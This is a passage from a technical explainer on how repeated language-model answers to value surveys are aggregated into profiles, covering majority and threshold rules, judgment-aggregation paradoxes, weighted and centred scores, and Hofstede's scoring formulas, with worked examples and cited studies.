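However, detection depends heavily on the classifier. The classifier used for these figures found no value in 46.9% of the answers. Chetvergov and colleagues looked at eight answers where it found no value and another classifier gave a strong result, and all eight contained an explicit statement about a value. They picked these answers because the classifiers disagreed, so the eight can't be used to estimate an overall error rate.

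Universalism may be particularly affected because the classifier often missed statements about responsibility for the environment, which belong to this value. When a different classifier scored the same extracted passages, universalism ranked first instead of ninth. The second classifier detects only whether a value is present, not its direction, so the two rankings are not directly comparable. Still, the low detection rate for universalism could reflect the first classifier's errors more than the models' values.

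### Pro, con, both and neither

Researchers have used these counts in two published scores. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared language models with the populations of different countries on 35 survey topics, such as divorce, abortion and confidence in the press. The prompt asked the model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise each interview, rather than to give its own opinion. Another model then labelled each summary "pro", "con" or "null".

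The score for a topic $t$, which they call value polarity, is the proportion of "pro" to "con" responses. Read as a share, this is

$$P_t = \frac{n_{\text{pro}}}{n_{\text{pro}} + n_{\text{con}}}.$$

If six imagined citizens favour legal divorce, two oppose it and two have no clear view, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A model's profile is a vector of 35 such scores, one per topic, so this method skips deciding which values underlie an opinion.

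Rystrøm and colleagues count a human survey answer as affirmative if it lies on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint. This makes the surveys comparable with the "pro" labels but discards how strongly people agree, since an answer just above the midpoint counts the same as one at the extreme.

The number of answers behind each share also varies. The researchers collected 300 responses for each combination of model and language, of which between 111 and 299 were usable. Each response contains ten imagined interviews, so an even spread over 35 topics gives roughly 32 to 85 interviews per topic. The effective number is probably smaller because interviews written in the same response can influence the ones that follow.

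A pro-or-con label has no place for an answer that supports both sides. Lyu and colleagues solve this by judging the two sides of each pair separately. A picture can support only A, only B, both or neither, and the score is

$$S = \frac{n_{A\,\text{only}} - n_{B\,\text{only}}}{n_{A\,\text{only}} + n_{B\,\text{only}} + n_{\text{both}}}.$$

Pictures that support both sides pull the score towards zero, while those that support neither don't affect it. The researchers separately report the share of pictures that support at least one side. They stress that "neither" means too little evidence, not a neutral picture.

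One of the generators, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, produced 944 pictures of situations involving uncertainty. Of these, 269 expressed only a need for certainty, 316 only a tolerance of ambiguity, 138 both and 221 neither. The score is therefore

$$S = \frac{269 - 316}{269 + 316 + 138} = \frac{-47}{723} \approx -0.065.$$

Leaving out "both" would give −0.080, and adding "neither" to the denominator would give −0.050. All three figures are small, and the 95% confidence interval for $S$ runs from −0.192 to 0.062, so the data do not show which way the generator leans.

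The count of "both" is more informative here. Pictures labelled "both" made up 19% of this generator's pictures with a usable label, compared with 4–12% for the other five generators. It often adds slogans and dialogue that clash with the scene. In one picture, a screen shows a message asking festival visitors to trust an inexperienced new team, while a sceptical visitor holds a cup that reads "We'll see."

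The score $S$ alone cannot distinguish pictures that support both A and B from disagreement between pictures. It is zero if all 100 pictures support both, and also if 50 support only A and 50 support only B, so the separate counts are needed to tell the two cases apart.

The same thing happens in the worked example if each item takes the place of a picture. An item counts as "both" if at least one run supports the value and at least one opposes it.

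| Value | Support only | Oppose only | Both | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Benevolence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-direction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Benevolence has fallen from a net score of 0.60 to zero, the same score as self-direction. The counts show that the model's answers on benevolence vary between runs, while its answers to the two self-direction items are consistent but opposite. One opposing run in five is enough to move an item into "both", because this way of sorting items applies union to the runs.

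## Majority rules and thresholds

Under a majority rule, a single stray answer rarely decides the result. In the worked example, the union rule put each of the three benevolence items under "both" because of one opposing run, but a majority of the runs supports benevolence on all three.

Researchers take majorities at two different points. A majority across runs turns the repeated answers to one item into a single label. A majority across items then decides whether a value enters the profile. Doing both in turn gives this result:

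| Value | Items on which most runs support the value | In the profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Benevolence | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Self-direction | 1 of 2 | Tie |

Whether self-direction belongs in the profile depends on the exact rule.

### Plurality, strict majority and thresholds

Let $n$ be the number of usable runs of an item and $s$ the number that carry a given label. Four rules are common:

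- **Plurality** keeps the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half of the runs. On a scale with eleven options, an answer that appears in 6 of 20 runs can win.
- **Strict majority** keeps a label if $s/n > 1/2$.
- **An adjustable threshold** keeps a label if $s/n \geq \tau$, where the researcher chooses $\tau$.
- **A Bayesian threshold** replaces $s/n$ with an estimate that allows for the small number of runs. If every rate of support between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the estimate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

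The rules also differ in how they handle ties and invalid answers.

| Rule | In a tie between support and opposition | With refusals and other invalid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Needs a tie-break | "Refused" can win unless the researcher removes it first |
| Strict majority | Keeps neither side | Counting refusals in $n$ makes a majority harder to reach |
| Adjustable threshold | Keeps both sides if $\tau = 0.5$, neither if $\tau$ is higher | Counting refusals in $n$ makes the threshold harder to reach |
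| Bayesian threshold | Keeps neither side at a threshold of 0.5 | Leaving refusals out of $n$ moves the estimate towards 0.5 |

An odd number of runs prevents ties only if every run gives one of two answers. One refusal in five runs leaves four answers, which can split two to two.

The outcome of a majority rule can depend on how refusals are counted. Suppose three of ten runs support a value, one opposes it and six are refusals. Support is 75% of the usable runs but only 30% of all runs, and a plurality rule that counts refusals as an answer would give the label "refused". A majority label, like an average, should therefore be reported with its coverage, which in this example is four usable runs out of ten.

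At a threshold of 0.5, the Bayesian rule is identical to a strict majority, because $(s+1)/(n+2)$ exceeds one half exactly when $s$ exceeds $n/2$. The two rules differ at higher thresholds. At 0.8, a label that appears in two of two runs fails, with an estimate of 3/4, while one that appears in ten of ten passes, with an estimate of 11/12.

Raising an ordinary threshold moves the result from union towards intersection. In the next table, the threshold applies to the runs of each item, and a strict majority of the items then determines the profile.

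| Supporting runs required | Security items | Benevolence items | Self-direction items | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | Security, benevolence |
| More than half | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | Security, benevolence |
| At least 80% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | Benevolence |
| All | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | Empty |

### Answers with several labels

A vote becomes more complicated when one answer can contain several choices. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, faced this problem in a survey about the use of AI in security operations centres, the teams that watch for cyberattacks. They asked six language models to play each of six real professionals and ran every model ten times. They took the plurality for questions with a single answer and the median for ratings. For questions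 that allowed several options, they compared three rules:

- the exact set of options that occurred most often,
- every option that appeared in at least half of the runs,
- every option whose Bayesian estimate was above 0.5.

With ten runs, the last two rules differ only for an option that appears exactly five times. The 50% rule includes that option, but the Bayesian rule excludes it because its estimate is 6/12, which is not above 0.5.

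The exact-set rule can give quite a different result. Suppose that ten runs of a value item produce these sets of labels:

| Set of labels | Runs |
|---|---|
| Security | 4 |
| Security and benevolence | 3 |
| Benevolence and conformity | 3 |

The most frequent set contains only security, but benevolence appears in six runs, so the other two rules return both security and benevolence. Voting on each label separately can also produce a set that no run gave. If three runs give {security, benevolence}, {benevolence, conformity} and {security, conformity}, each value has two votes out of three, so the result is {security, benevolence, conformity}.

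Giarimpampa and colleagues used the exact-set rule for their main results and the other two as checks. Even their most stable models gave answers that only partly overlapped from run to run. Voting reduced each simulated professional to one answer per question, but these answers still agreed little with the real professionals' answers.

### The order of the steps

Suppose a value has three items, each with five runs, and 5, 2 and 2 of the runs support it. Pooling all the runs gives 9 of 15, or 60%, so the value has a majority. If we first take the majority within each item, only one of the three items supports the value, so it is left out of the profile.

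The pooled share can also fall below half when most items have a majority. If three items have 3, 3 and 0 supporting runs out of five each, two of them have a majority, but the pooled share is 6 of 15.

The results differ because voting within items discards the margins. In the first example, the unanimous item counts as one vote for the value, just as a narrow majority would, and the four supporting runs in the other two items don't affect the result.

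In the worked example, the security items have 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1 supporting runs, which is close to such a reversal. If one supporting run moved from Sec-3 to Sec-5, the counts would be 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2. The pooled share would still be 64%, but only two items would have a majority, so security would no longer be in the profile.

The majority result for Sec-3 could easily change. If the model's true rate of support on this item is 60%, five new runs would fail to produce a majority in support about 32% of the time.

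Pooling is suited to finding which way a typical answer leans, and voting within items to finding on how many issues the model leans that way. If a report mentions only "majority voting", readers cannot tell which of these questions its results answer.

### Noise and shared bias

All five runs support security on Sec-1, and three of the five do on Sec-3. Taking the majority across runs records both items as "supports security", which hides the variation in the model's answers to Sec-3.

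In return, a strict majority removes most isolated errors. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of wrongly getting the label "supports tradition", independently of the others. Over five runs, union would include the false label 23% of the time, but a strict majority would include it about 0.1% of the time. Voting does not remove a labelling error that recurs in every run.

The benefit of voting depends on how often a single answer is right. The following table assumes independent answers to a question with two options.

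| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting makes the result worse in the last row. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) warn in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* that combining labels may amplify a systematic bias instead of reducing it. They find majority voting suitable when most annotators are accurate and about equally so. They also advise caution with subjective tasks, where several answers may be equally valid but a vote keeps only one.

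Voting across repeated runs of one model removes much of the randomness between them, but it cannot remove the effect of a leading question, which influences every run. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend repeated runs for finding a stable central tendency, but they caution that a perfectly stable measure can still be biased.

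It is also unclear what would count as a "right" answer in a value survey. An annotator can mislabel a text, but a model that approves of the park cameras in 60% of runs and disapproves in 40% is not making a mistake in the 40%. More runs make it more certain that the majority label will be "approves", but that label still leaves out how often the model disapproves.

### Majority answers in two survey studies

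Only testing can show whether all this affects a study's conclusions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models to predict how each of 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, from six facts about the person, such as age and party identification. They ran the base prompt ten times per person and question, ran six versions of the prompt three times each, and took the most frequent answer as the prediction.

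Ties went to the lower number on the scale, which was the more agreeing or confident answer. They affected at most 4.4% of respondents in any condition. Choosing the higher number instead changed weighted kappa, a version of the agreement measure that penalises large errors more, by at most 0.01.

Huang and Lee then replaced the vote with two alternatives. In the first, they drew one run at random for each person and repeated this 500 times. In the second, they pooled the answers from all runs into one distribution, which gives no prediction for any individual. They had previously made 24 comparisons of how far different prompts moved the predicted distribution towards or away from the real one. The direction of all 24 stayed the same under both alternatives.

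The vote did not cause the models' lack of variety either. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions about vaccine safety had 26% of the variance of people's answers when the researchers used the most frequent answer across runs, and 27% when they used single runs.

This is good evidence that the voting rule did not drive these particular results, but the test was easy. The temperature was 0.2, and two of the three models gave almost the same answer every time, so voting could change little. The single-run comparison was also coarse because there were only three runs per prompt version.

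The same data contain a bias that majority voting could not correct. Of the real respondents, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted this answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. Each model's predictions were already votes over ten runs. A vote among the three models could give a neutral majority for at most 1% of respondents, because GPT-5.4-mini never chose the neutral answer and both Gemini and Claude would have to.

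Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used majority answers on a larger scale. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each, and compared the results with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, they took the distance between a person's answer and the model's majority answer, divided it by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. The average over all questions is the person's alignment with the model. They call their rule for choosing the model's answer a majority vote, but on scales with up to eleven options it works as a plurality vote.

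The models differed greatly in how much the vote had to smooth over:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same answer in every usable run | 77% | 15% |
| Answers that differed from the majority answer | 5% | 25% |
| Questions whose majority answer changed at least once on resampling | 4 of 45 | 23 of 45 |

For the last row, Wightman and colleagues tested the vote by resampling each model's recorded answers 200 times and taking the vote again each time. Across all ten models, 336 of the 450 majority answers never changed, and the other 114, about a quarter, changed at least once.

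These changes affect the alignment scores. When the researchers held the majority answers fixed and resampled only the people, the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 ran from 0.608 to 0.609. When they resampled the model's answers too, it ran from 0.594 to 0.650. Some of the extra width comes from questions that dropped out when a model gave no usable majority answer. Still, the narrow interval ignores uncertainty in the model's answers and so greatly overstates the score's precision.

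The differences between groups were much more stable. People in Sweden, for example, were closer to the models on average than people in Bulgaria, and the overall pattern across countries persisted under the resampling. Wightman and colleagues conclude that comparisons between groups are dependable but a model's exact alignment score means little.

The majority vote also hides how often models refused to answer. The researchers excluded eight of 53 questions because at least one model refused them in all 20 runs. They kept a question if every model gave at least one usable answer, so a majority answer could in principle be based on very few runs. Most of the excluded questions concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the scores are least informative about the areas where models were reluctant to answer.

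### Contradictory majorities

So far, each vote has concerned one label at a time. Majorities on several connected questions can contradict each other even if every run is consistent. Suppose that three runs rank the values of the worked example as follows:

| Run | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction |
| 2 | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security |
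| 3 | Self-direction | Security | Benevolence |

Security ranks above benevolence in runs 1 and 3, benevolence ranks above self-direction in runs 1 and 2, and self-direction ranks above security in runs 2 and 3. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle with no top value. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

This also happens outside rankings. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

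| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The same could happen with three runs of a model on the park cameras. Two runs might accept that the cameras would reduce crime, and two might accept that the loss of privacy is tolerable. If only one run accepts both premises, the other two reject the cameras.

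List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two independent statements, the combined statement that both are true, and its negation. In terms of runs, it says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent runs.
- It gives every run equal weight.
- It decides each statement only from the runs' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for all statements.
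- Its results are complete (they accept each statement or its negation), consistent, and include whatever follows logically from them.

The theorem also holds for odd numbers of runs, so ties are not the cause. The choice of logic does matter. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, a 2026 paper on judgments about what is possible or necessary, cites work by Porello in which majority voting stays consistent under some non-classical logics.

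*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), a sequel with the same main title, connects the court example to the majority cycle. A ranking is a set of judgments such as "security ranks above benevolence", and these judgments constrain one another because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

The problem does not affect the fifty labels of the worked example, because they are not logically connected. A model can be labeled as supporting security on Sec-1 and opposing it on Sec-5 without contradiction. The problem arises when a researcher takes majority votes on comparisons between values, or on reasons and conclusions together.

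One solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which would make the defendant liable. But voting only on the conclusion would clear the defendant, so the verdict depends on the choice of what to vote on.

Another option is to require a larger majority. With $k$ statements, counting a statement and its negation as one, any threshold above $(k-1)/k$ guarantees consistency. For three comparisons, each needs more than two thirds of the runs. Fewer than a third of the runs then reject each accepted comparison, so at least one run accepts them all. Since that run is consistent, the accepted comparisons are too. However, a higher threshold can leave the profile with no ranking at all. In the cycle above, each comparison has exactly two thirds of the runs, so none passes.

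A researcher can also vote on whole answers, as the exact-set rule of Giarimpampa and colleagues does. The winner is an answer that some run gave, so it is as consistent as that run. In the cycle, however, each of the three rankings gets one vote, so they tie.

Finally, List and Pettit show that majority voting over an odd number of runs never produces a contradiction if the researcher can arrange the runs from left to right so that, for every statement, all the runs that accept it are on one side of all the runs that reject it. The middle run then agrees with the majority on every statement. The three runs in the cycle cannot be arranged this way. Each is the only run to reject one of the majority's comparisons, so all three would have to be at an end of the line, where there is room for only two.

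## Weighted averages

A weighted average lets some survey items count for more than others, whereas counting and majority voting give every item equal weight. A researcher may want unequal weights if, for example, some labels are doubtful or half the survey is about one topic.

Let $x_i$ be the score of item $i$ on a value, such as the share of its runs that support the value, and let $w_i \geq 0$ be the item's weight. The weighted mean over all items about the value is

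$$\bar{x}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles both the weighted sum of the scores and the sum of the weights. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and leave the plain mean, so using a plain mean assumes that every item deserves the same weight.

In the worked example, an obvious weight is $a_i$, the number of annotators who agreed with the label. Sec-1, Sec-2 and Dir-2 get a weight of 3, and the other items get 5. The score for security becomes

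$$\frac{3(1.0) + 3(1.0) + 5(0.6) + 5(0.4) + 5(0.2)}{3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5} = \frac{12}{21} \approx 0.57,$$

down from 0.64. Self-direction rises from 0.50 to 5/8, or 0.625, and overtakes security. Benevolence stays at 0.80, and no other weights could move it, because its three items have the same score.

Weights matter only where items disagree, and even then only if the weights rise or fall with the scores. The exact relation is

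$$\bar{x}_w - \bar{x} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, x)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the plain mean, $\bar{w}$ is the mean weight and Cov is the covariance across items. The doubtful labels for security belong to the two items with the strongest support, so weighting lowers the score. For self-direction, the doubtful label belongs to the item with no support, so weighting raises it.

How much less weight a doubtful label should get is a matter of judgement. Squaring the number of annotators, for instance, reduces the weight of doubtful labels further, and the most extreme option is to drop those items.

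| Treatment of the three doubtful labels | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by agreement | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Weighted by agreement squared | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Dropped | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Self-direction moves from last place to first as the penalty grows, although the model's answers are the same in every row.

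### Centring

PVQ scoring averages the items for each value with equal weights, then centres the result by subtracting the mean over all items. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, applied this scoring to the answers of 959 Americans who had filled in a 57-item version. That version has three items for each of 19 values (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026, *AI and My Values*), so the mean over all items equals the mean over the values. In the PVQ-40, the number of items varies by value, so values with more items have more influence on the mean that is subtracted.

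Suppose that two respondents rate three values, each measured by the same number of items:

| | Value A | Value B | Value C | Mean | Centred profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | (0.6, 0.4, −1.0) |
| Respondent 2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 | (0.6, 0.4, −1.0) |

Centring corrects a response bias if respondent 1 tends to agree with everything, but it removes a real difference if respondent 1 cares more about all three values. The ratings alone don't show which is the case.

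Language models can differ greatly in their overall level of scores. In the PVQ-40 results of Song and colleagues, the ten value scores range from 3.17 to 6.00 for Qwen3-30B and from 1.00 to 2.67 for Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen3-30B's lowest score is above Qwen2.5-7B's highest. For universalism, Qwen3-30B scores 5.25 and Qwen2.5-7B scores 2.67, but centring changes these scores to about −0.1 and +0.9, which reverses their order. Centred scores are right for finding which values each model prioritises, but they can't show which model endorses universalism more strongly.

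It is also less clear for models than for people that the level just reflects a habit of using the scale. The portraits describe human beings, so a model might rate all of them low because it does not describe itself as a person.

Centring also cannot recover differences between values that are all rated at the top of the scale. Qwen3-30B gave five of the ten values the maximum of 6.00, so all five get the same centred score, even though a longer scale might have separated them.

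A negative centred score means that a respondent rated a value below their own average, not necessarily that they oppose it. Respondent 1 rated value C at 4.1, which is above the middle of the six-point scale, but its centred score is −1.0. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use centred profiles to tailor a chatbot's advice. In their prompt, they instruct the model to give low priority to relevant values with negative scores, and they describe these values as unimportant to the user. For someone who rates nearly everything highly, "less important than the rest" would be more accurate.

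#### Forced negative correlations

When each value is measured with the same number of questions, the centred scores add up to zero, so one score can rise only if others fall. With ten values, raising the security rating by one point raises its centred score by 0.9 and lowers each of the other nine by 0.1, even though the answers about those nine are unchanged.

This makes the scores negatively correlated across respondents. If $k$ centred scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the variance of their sum is

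$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\bar{\rho}\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{\rho} = -\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

After centring, the average correlation is −0.5 for three values, −0.11 for ten and −0.06 for nineteen. Schwartz's theory predicts negative correlations between opposite values, but centring produces some of them by arithmetic alone. A weak negative correlation between security and self-direction across centred model profiles, for example, is therefore poor evidence that the models treat the two as conflicting.

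### Equal weight for what?

"Equal weights" could mean equal weight for each run, item, scenario or topic, and these can give different results. A micro-average pools all observations at once, while a macro-average first averages within groups and then across them. If group $s$ has $n_s$ observations $x_{sr}$ and there are $G$ groups, the formulas are

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_s \sum_r x_{sr}}{\sum_s n_s}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_s \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_r x_{sr}.$$

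The micro-average and macro-average agree if every group has the same size. In the worked example, each item has five runs, so pooling the runs and averaging the items give the same shares. But suppose the model refuses four of the five runs of Dir-2 and opposes self-direction in the remaining one. The micro-average for self-direction is then 5/6, or 0.83, because the refusals reduce Dir-2's weight to a fifth of Dir-1's. The macro-average is still 0.50, but a single answer now has half the weight.

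Pooling runs also makes a score look more precise than it is. Didenko and colleagues argue that standard errors should be computed from the item means, because repeated answers to one question are not independent. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of runs per item and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same item. With five runs per item and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so fifty answers to ten items give about as much precision as twelve independent answers.

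#### Scenarios and bundled questions

Song and colleagues scored models by the probabilities of prewritten replies. Several replies to one query could carry the same value tag, so queries could contribute different numbers of replies to a value's score. The number of tagged replies ranged from 11 for self-direction to 64 for power. They chose a macro-average, which gives every query the same weight, reasoning that replies to one query share its context and so provide overlapping evidence. The macro-average also matches ordinary questionnaire scoring, where each item counts once.

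The World Values Survey raises a similar problem because it gives each box on some of its checklists a separate question number. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) bundles these boxes into one question by averaging their scores, then gives the bundle the same weight as any other question on its axis, such as religiosity or trust in institutions. On an axis with one ten-box checklist and two ordinary questions, the checklist would have 83% of the weight without bundling and 33% with it.

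Bundling assumes that the boxes are partial answers to one question. If they cover ten separate issues, bundling removes most of their influence. The study also shows that weighting questions equally within each axis does not weight them equally overall, because 74 of its 101 questions belong to only one axis, 14 to several and 13 to none.

#### Topics

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately nine open models could imitate the survey answers of population groups in 59 countries. They used 160 World Values Survey questions from 11 topics, which they call value dimensions. The largest topic (social values, norms and stereotypes) has 42 questions, and the smallest (religious values) has four.

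| | Equal weight per question | Equal weight per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the score from social values (42 questions) | 26% | 9% |
| Share of the score from religious values (4 questions) | 2.5% | 9% |
| Weight of one religious question relative to one social question | 1 | 10.5 |

Jian and colleagues gave each dimension equal weight so that topics with many questions would not dominate. As a result, each religious question counts more than ten times as much as a question on social values, and an odd answer to it distorts the average correspondingly more. They removed a twelfth dimension, perceptions of corruption, because it had only one question, which would have had as much weight as all 42 questions on social values combined.

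Giving each dimension equal weight also makes sense only if the survey's designers divided the subject sensibly. If they had split the social values dimension in two, its questions would have counted for nearly twice as much.

The best weights may depend on how people will use the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *CDEval*, wrote 2,953 questions with two options each, covering Hofstede's six cultural dimensions in seven areas of life. The original GPT-4 chose the individualist option over the collectivist one with these frequencies:

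| Area | Score for individualism |
|---|---|
| Work | 0.44 |
| Science | 0.47 |
| Family | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.62 |
| Wellness | 0.62 |
| Lifestyle | 0.62 |
| Arts | 0.63 |

With equal weight for each area, the mean is 0.56, which leans towards individualism. For a company that wants an office assistant, the average of work and science may be more relevant, and it is 0.45, which leans towards collectivism. GPT-4 is an old model, but any average over areas of life can hide a reversal like this.

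### Weights taken from human data

Some surveys come with weights that researchers worked out from people's answers. One kind is the factor loading. Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that account for the way answers vary together, and an item's loading is the strength of its link to a dimension. A simple factor score has the form

$$f = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

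where $\lambda_i$ is the weight based on the loading, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of people's answers to item $i$. An item gets a large weight because it goes together with other items in the human data. This does not mean that it is morally more important.

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map reduces a subset of World Values Survey items to two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) placed Gemma-4-31B on the map by giving it the same items. When they told it to answer as a typical human, it landed among the Catholic European countries. When they named a country, it moved towards that country's position but did not reach it.

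The method assumes that the items are related in a model's answers as they are in people's. Suppose two items have the same weight, and people who agree with one usually agree with the other. A model that is two standard deviations above the human mean on one and two below it on the other gets a score of zero, the same as a model that is average on both. A very unusual combination of answers would then look like a moderate position on the map, so researchers should check the answers to individual items before interpreting a position.

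Didenko and colleagues use the same two axes without factor weights. Their scores are simple shares of choices, which are easier to interpret but do not translate directly into positions on the published map.

#### Hofstede's formulas

Hofstede's Values Survey Module 2013 has 24 questions with five answer options each. According to *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), which also notes criticism of the module's psychometric quality and its simplicity, each of the six dimensions uses four questions. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, list the formulas. If $m_k$ is the mean answer to question $k$, they are

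$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Power distance} &= 35(m_7 - m_2) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C_1\\
\text{Individualism} &= 35(m_4 - m_1) + 35(m_9 - m_6) + C_2\\
\text{Masculinity} &= 35(m_5 - m_3) + 35(m_8 - m_{10}) + C_3\\
\text{Uncertainty avoidance} &= 40(m_{18} - m_{15}) + 25(m_{21} - m_{24}) + C_4\\
\text{Long-term orientation} &= 40(m_{13} - m_{14}) + 25(m_{19} - m_{22}) + C_5\\
\text{Indulgence} &= 35(m_{12} - m_{11}) + 40(m_{17} - m_{16}) + C_6
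\end{aligned}
$$

Question 1, for example, asks how important it is for an ideal job to leave time for personal or home life, and question 9 asks about having a job that family and friends respect. The answer 1 means "of utmost importance", so placing high importance on personal time gives a low $m_1$, which raises individualism, while placing high importance on the respect of family and friends gives a low $m_9$, which lowers it.

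The weights in each formula add up to zero, so the result is a weighted sum rather than an average, which would require dividing by zero. As with centring, adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change the result, which removes the effect of a general preference for high or low numbers.

Large weights on few questions also make the scores sensitive to each answer. If a model's mean answer to a single question changes by one point, the score changes by 25 to 40 points. For comparison, the published power distance scores of Saudi Arabia (95) and the United States (40) are 55 points apart.

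The constants $C_1$ to $C_6$ cause a different problem. Researchers choose them freely, mainly to bring scores into a range from 0 to 100. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) and *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) both set them so that the midpoint is 50. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* then measures how closely a model matches a country by adding up the distances between the model's six scores and the country's published scores.

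Asseri and Asseri point out that nobody has published the constants behind the country scores. Suppose a model's answers give −10 for power distance before the constant is added. A constant of 50 puts the model at 40, the American score, while a constant of 105 puts it at 95, the Saudi score. The model's distance from a country therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of constant.

Differences between two profiles avoid this problem because the constant cancels if both use the same one. Asseri and Asseri asked JEV, a model that returns probabilities for the answer options instead of text, to answer as matched Saudi and American personas. In English, the Saudi personas scored 36.8 points higher than the American ones on power distance and 33.0 points lower on long-term orientation. In the published scores, Saudi Arabia is 55 points higher on power distance and 10 points higher on long-term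 orientation.

Even after subtraction, the human scores are an imperfect benchmark. According to the module's manual, scores are comparable only between samples that match in everything except nationality, but the published scores come from different samples, periods and versions of the survey.

### Weights for relevance and confidence

Weighting by annotator agreement, as in the worked example, assumes agreement measures label quality, so a misreading that all annotators share gets full weight. A value that people can legitimately interpret differently, such as humility, loses weight on every item, so the profile leans towards values that are easy to recognise.

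A label can also record how relevant a value is. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a language model give each of 19 values a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1 for a user's question. They multiply this number by the user's centred score,

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v,$$

and steer the chatbot's reply towards the two values with the highest products. The profile here belongs to a person, but the same weights could apply to a model's profile.

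Multiplying weights by centred scores can rank irrelevant values above relevant ones. A relevant value that matters less than average to the user might have $u_v = -0.4$ and $r_v = 1$, which gives −0.4, while an irrelevant value always gets 0. If only one relevant value has a positive score, the formula as written could put an irrelevant value in second place. Excluding irrelevant values before ranking would solve this.

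Answers could also be weighted by the model's own confidence in them, but this would be questionable. Asseri and Asseri recorded JEV's confidence but did not use it as a weight. Among the questions on uncertainty avoidance, JEV's mean confidence was 0.38 for whether an organisation's rules should never be broken and 0.75 for how often one feels nervous or tense. Weighting by confidence would make the second question count about twice as much as the first, for no reason connected with uncertainty avoidance. The weights would also change with the language, because JEV was less confident in Arabic than in English.

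### Weights fitted separately to each model

All the weights so far can be the same for every model. Wang and colleagues instead fitted weights to each model, to deal with answers that depend on the order of the options. They asked every question in three forms:

- **A/B:** choose option A or B.
- **Repeat:** repeat the preferred option word for word.
- **Compare:** say yes or no to whether one option is preferable to the other.

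Each form appeared twice, with the options in normal and reversed order. Some models tended to answer "yes" in the Compare form whichever option came first. Such a model chooses each option half the time, so its score is 0.5 whatever its values are. Giving this form less weight reduces this false neutrality.

For each model and form, $U_t$ counts how often the model's choice changed when the options changed places. The weight of form $t$, shared equally between its two orders, is

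$$w_t = \frac{e^{-U_t/1000}}{\sum_{j=1}^{3} e^{-U_j/1000}}.$$

The more often a model's choice flips, the less the form counts. The resulting weights differ enormously between models, all of them from 2023:

| Model | A/B | Repeat | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
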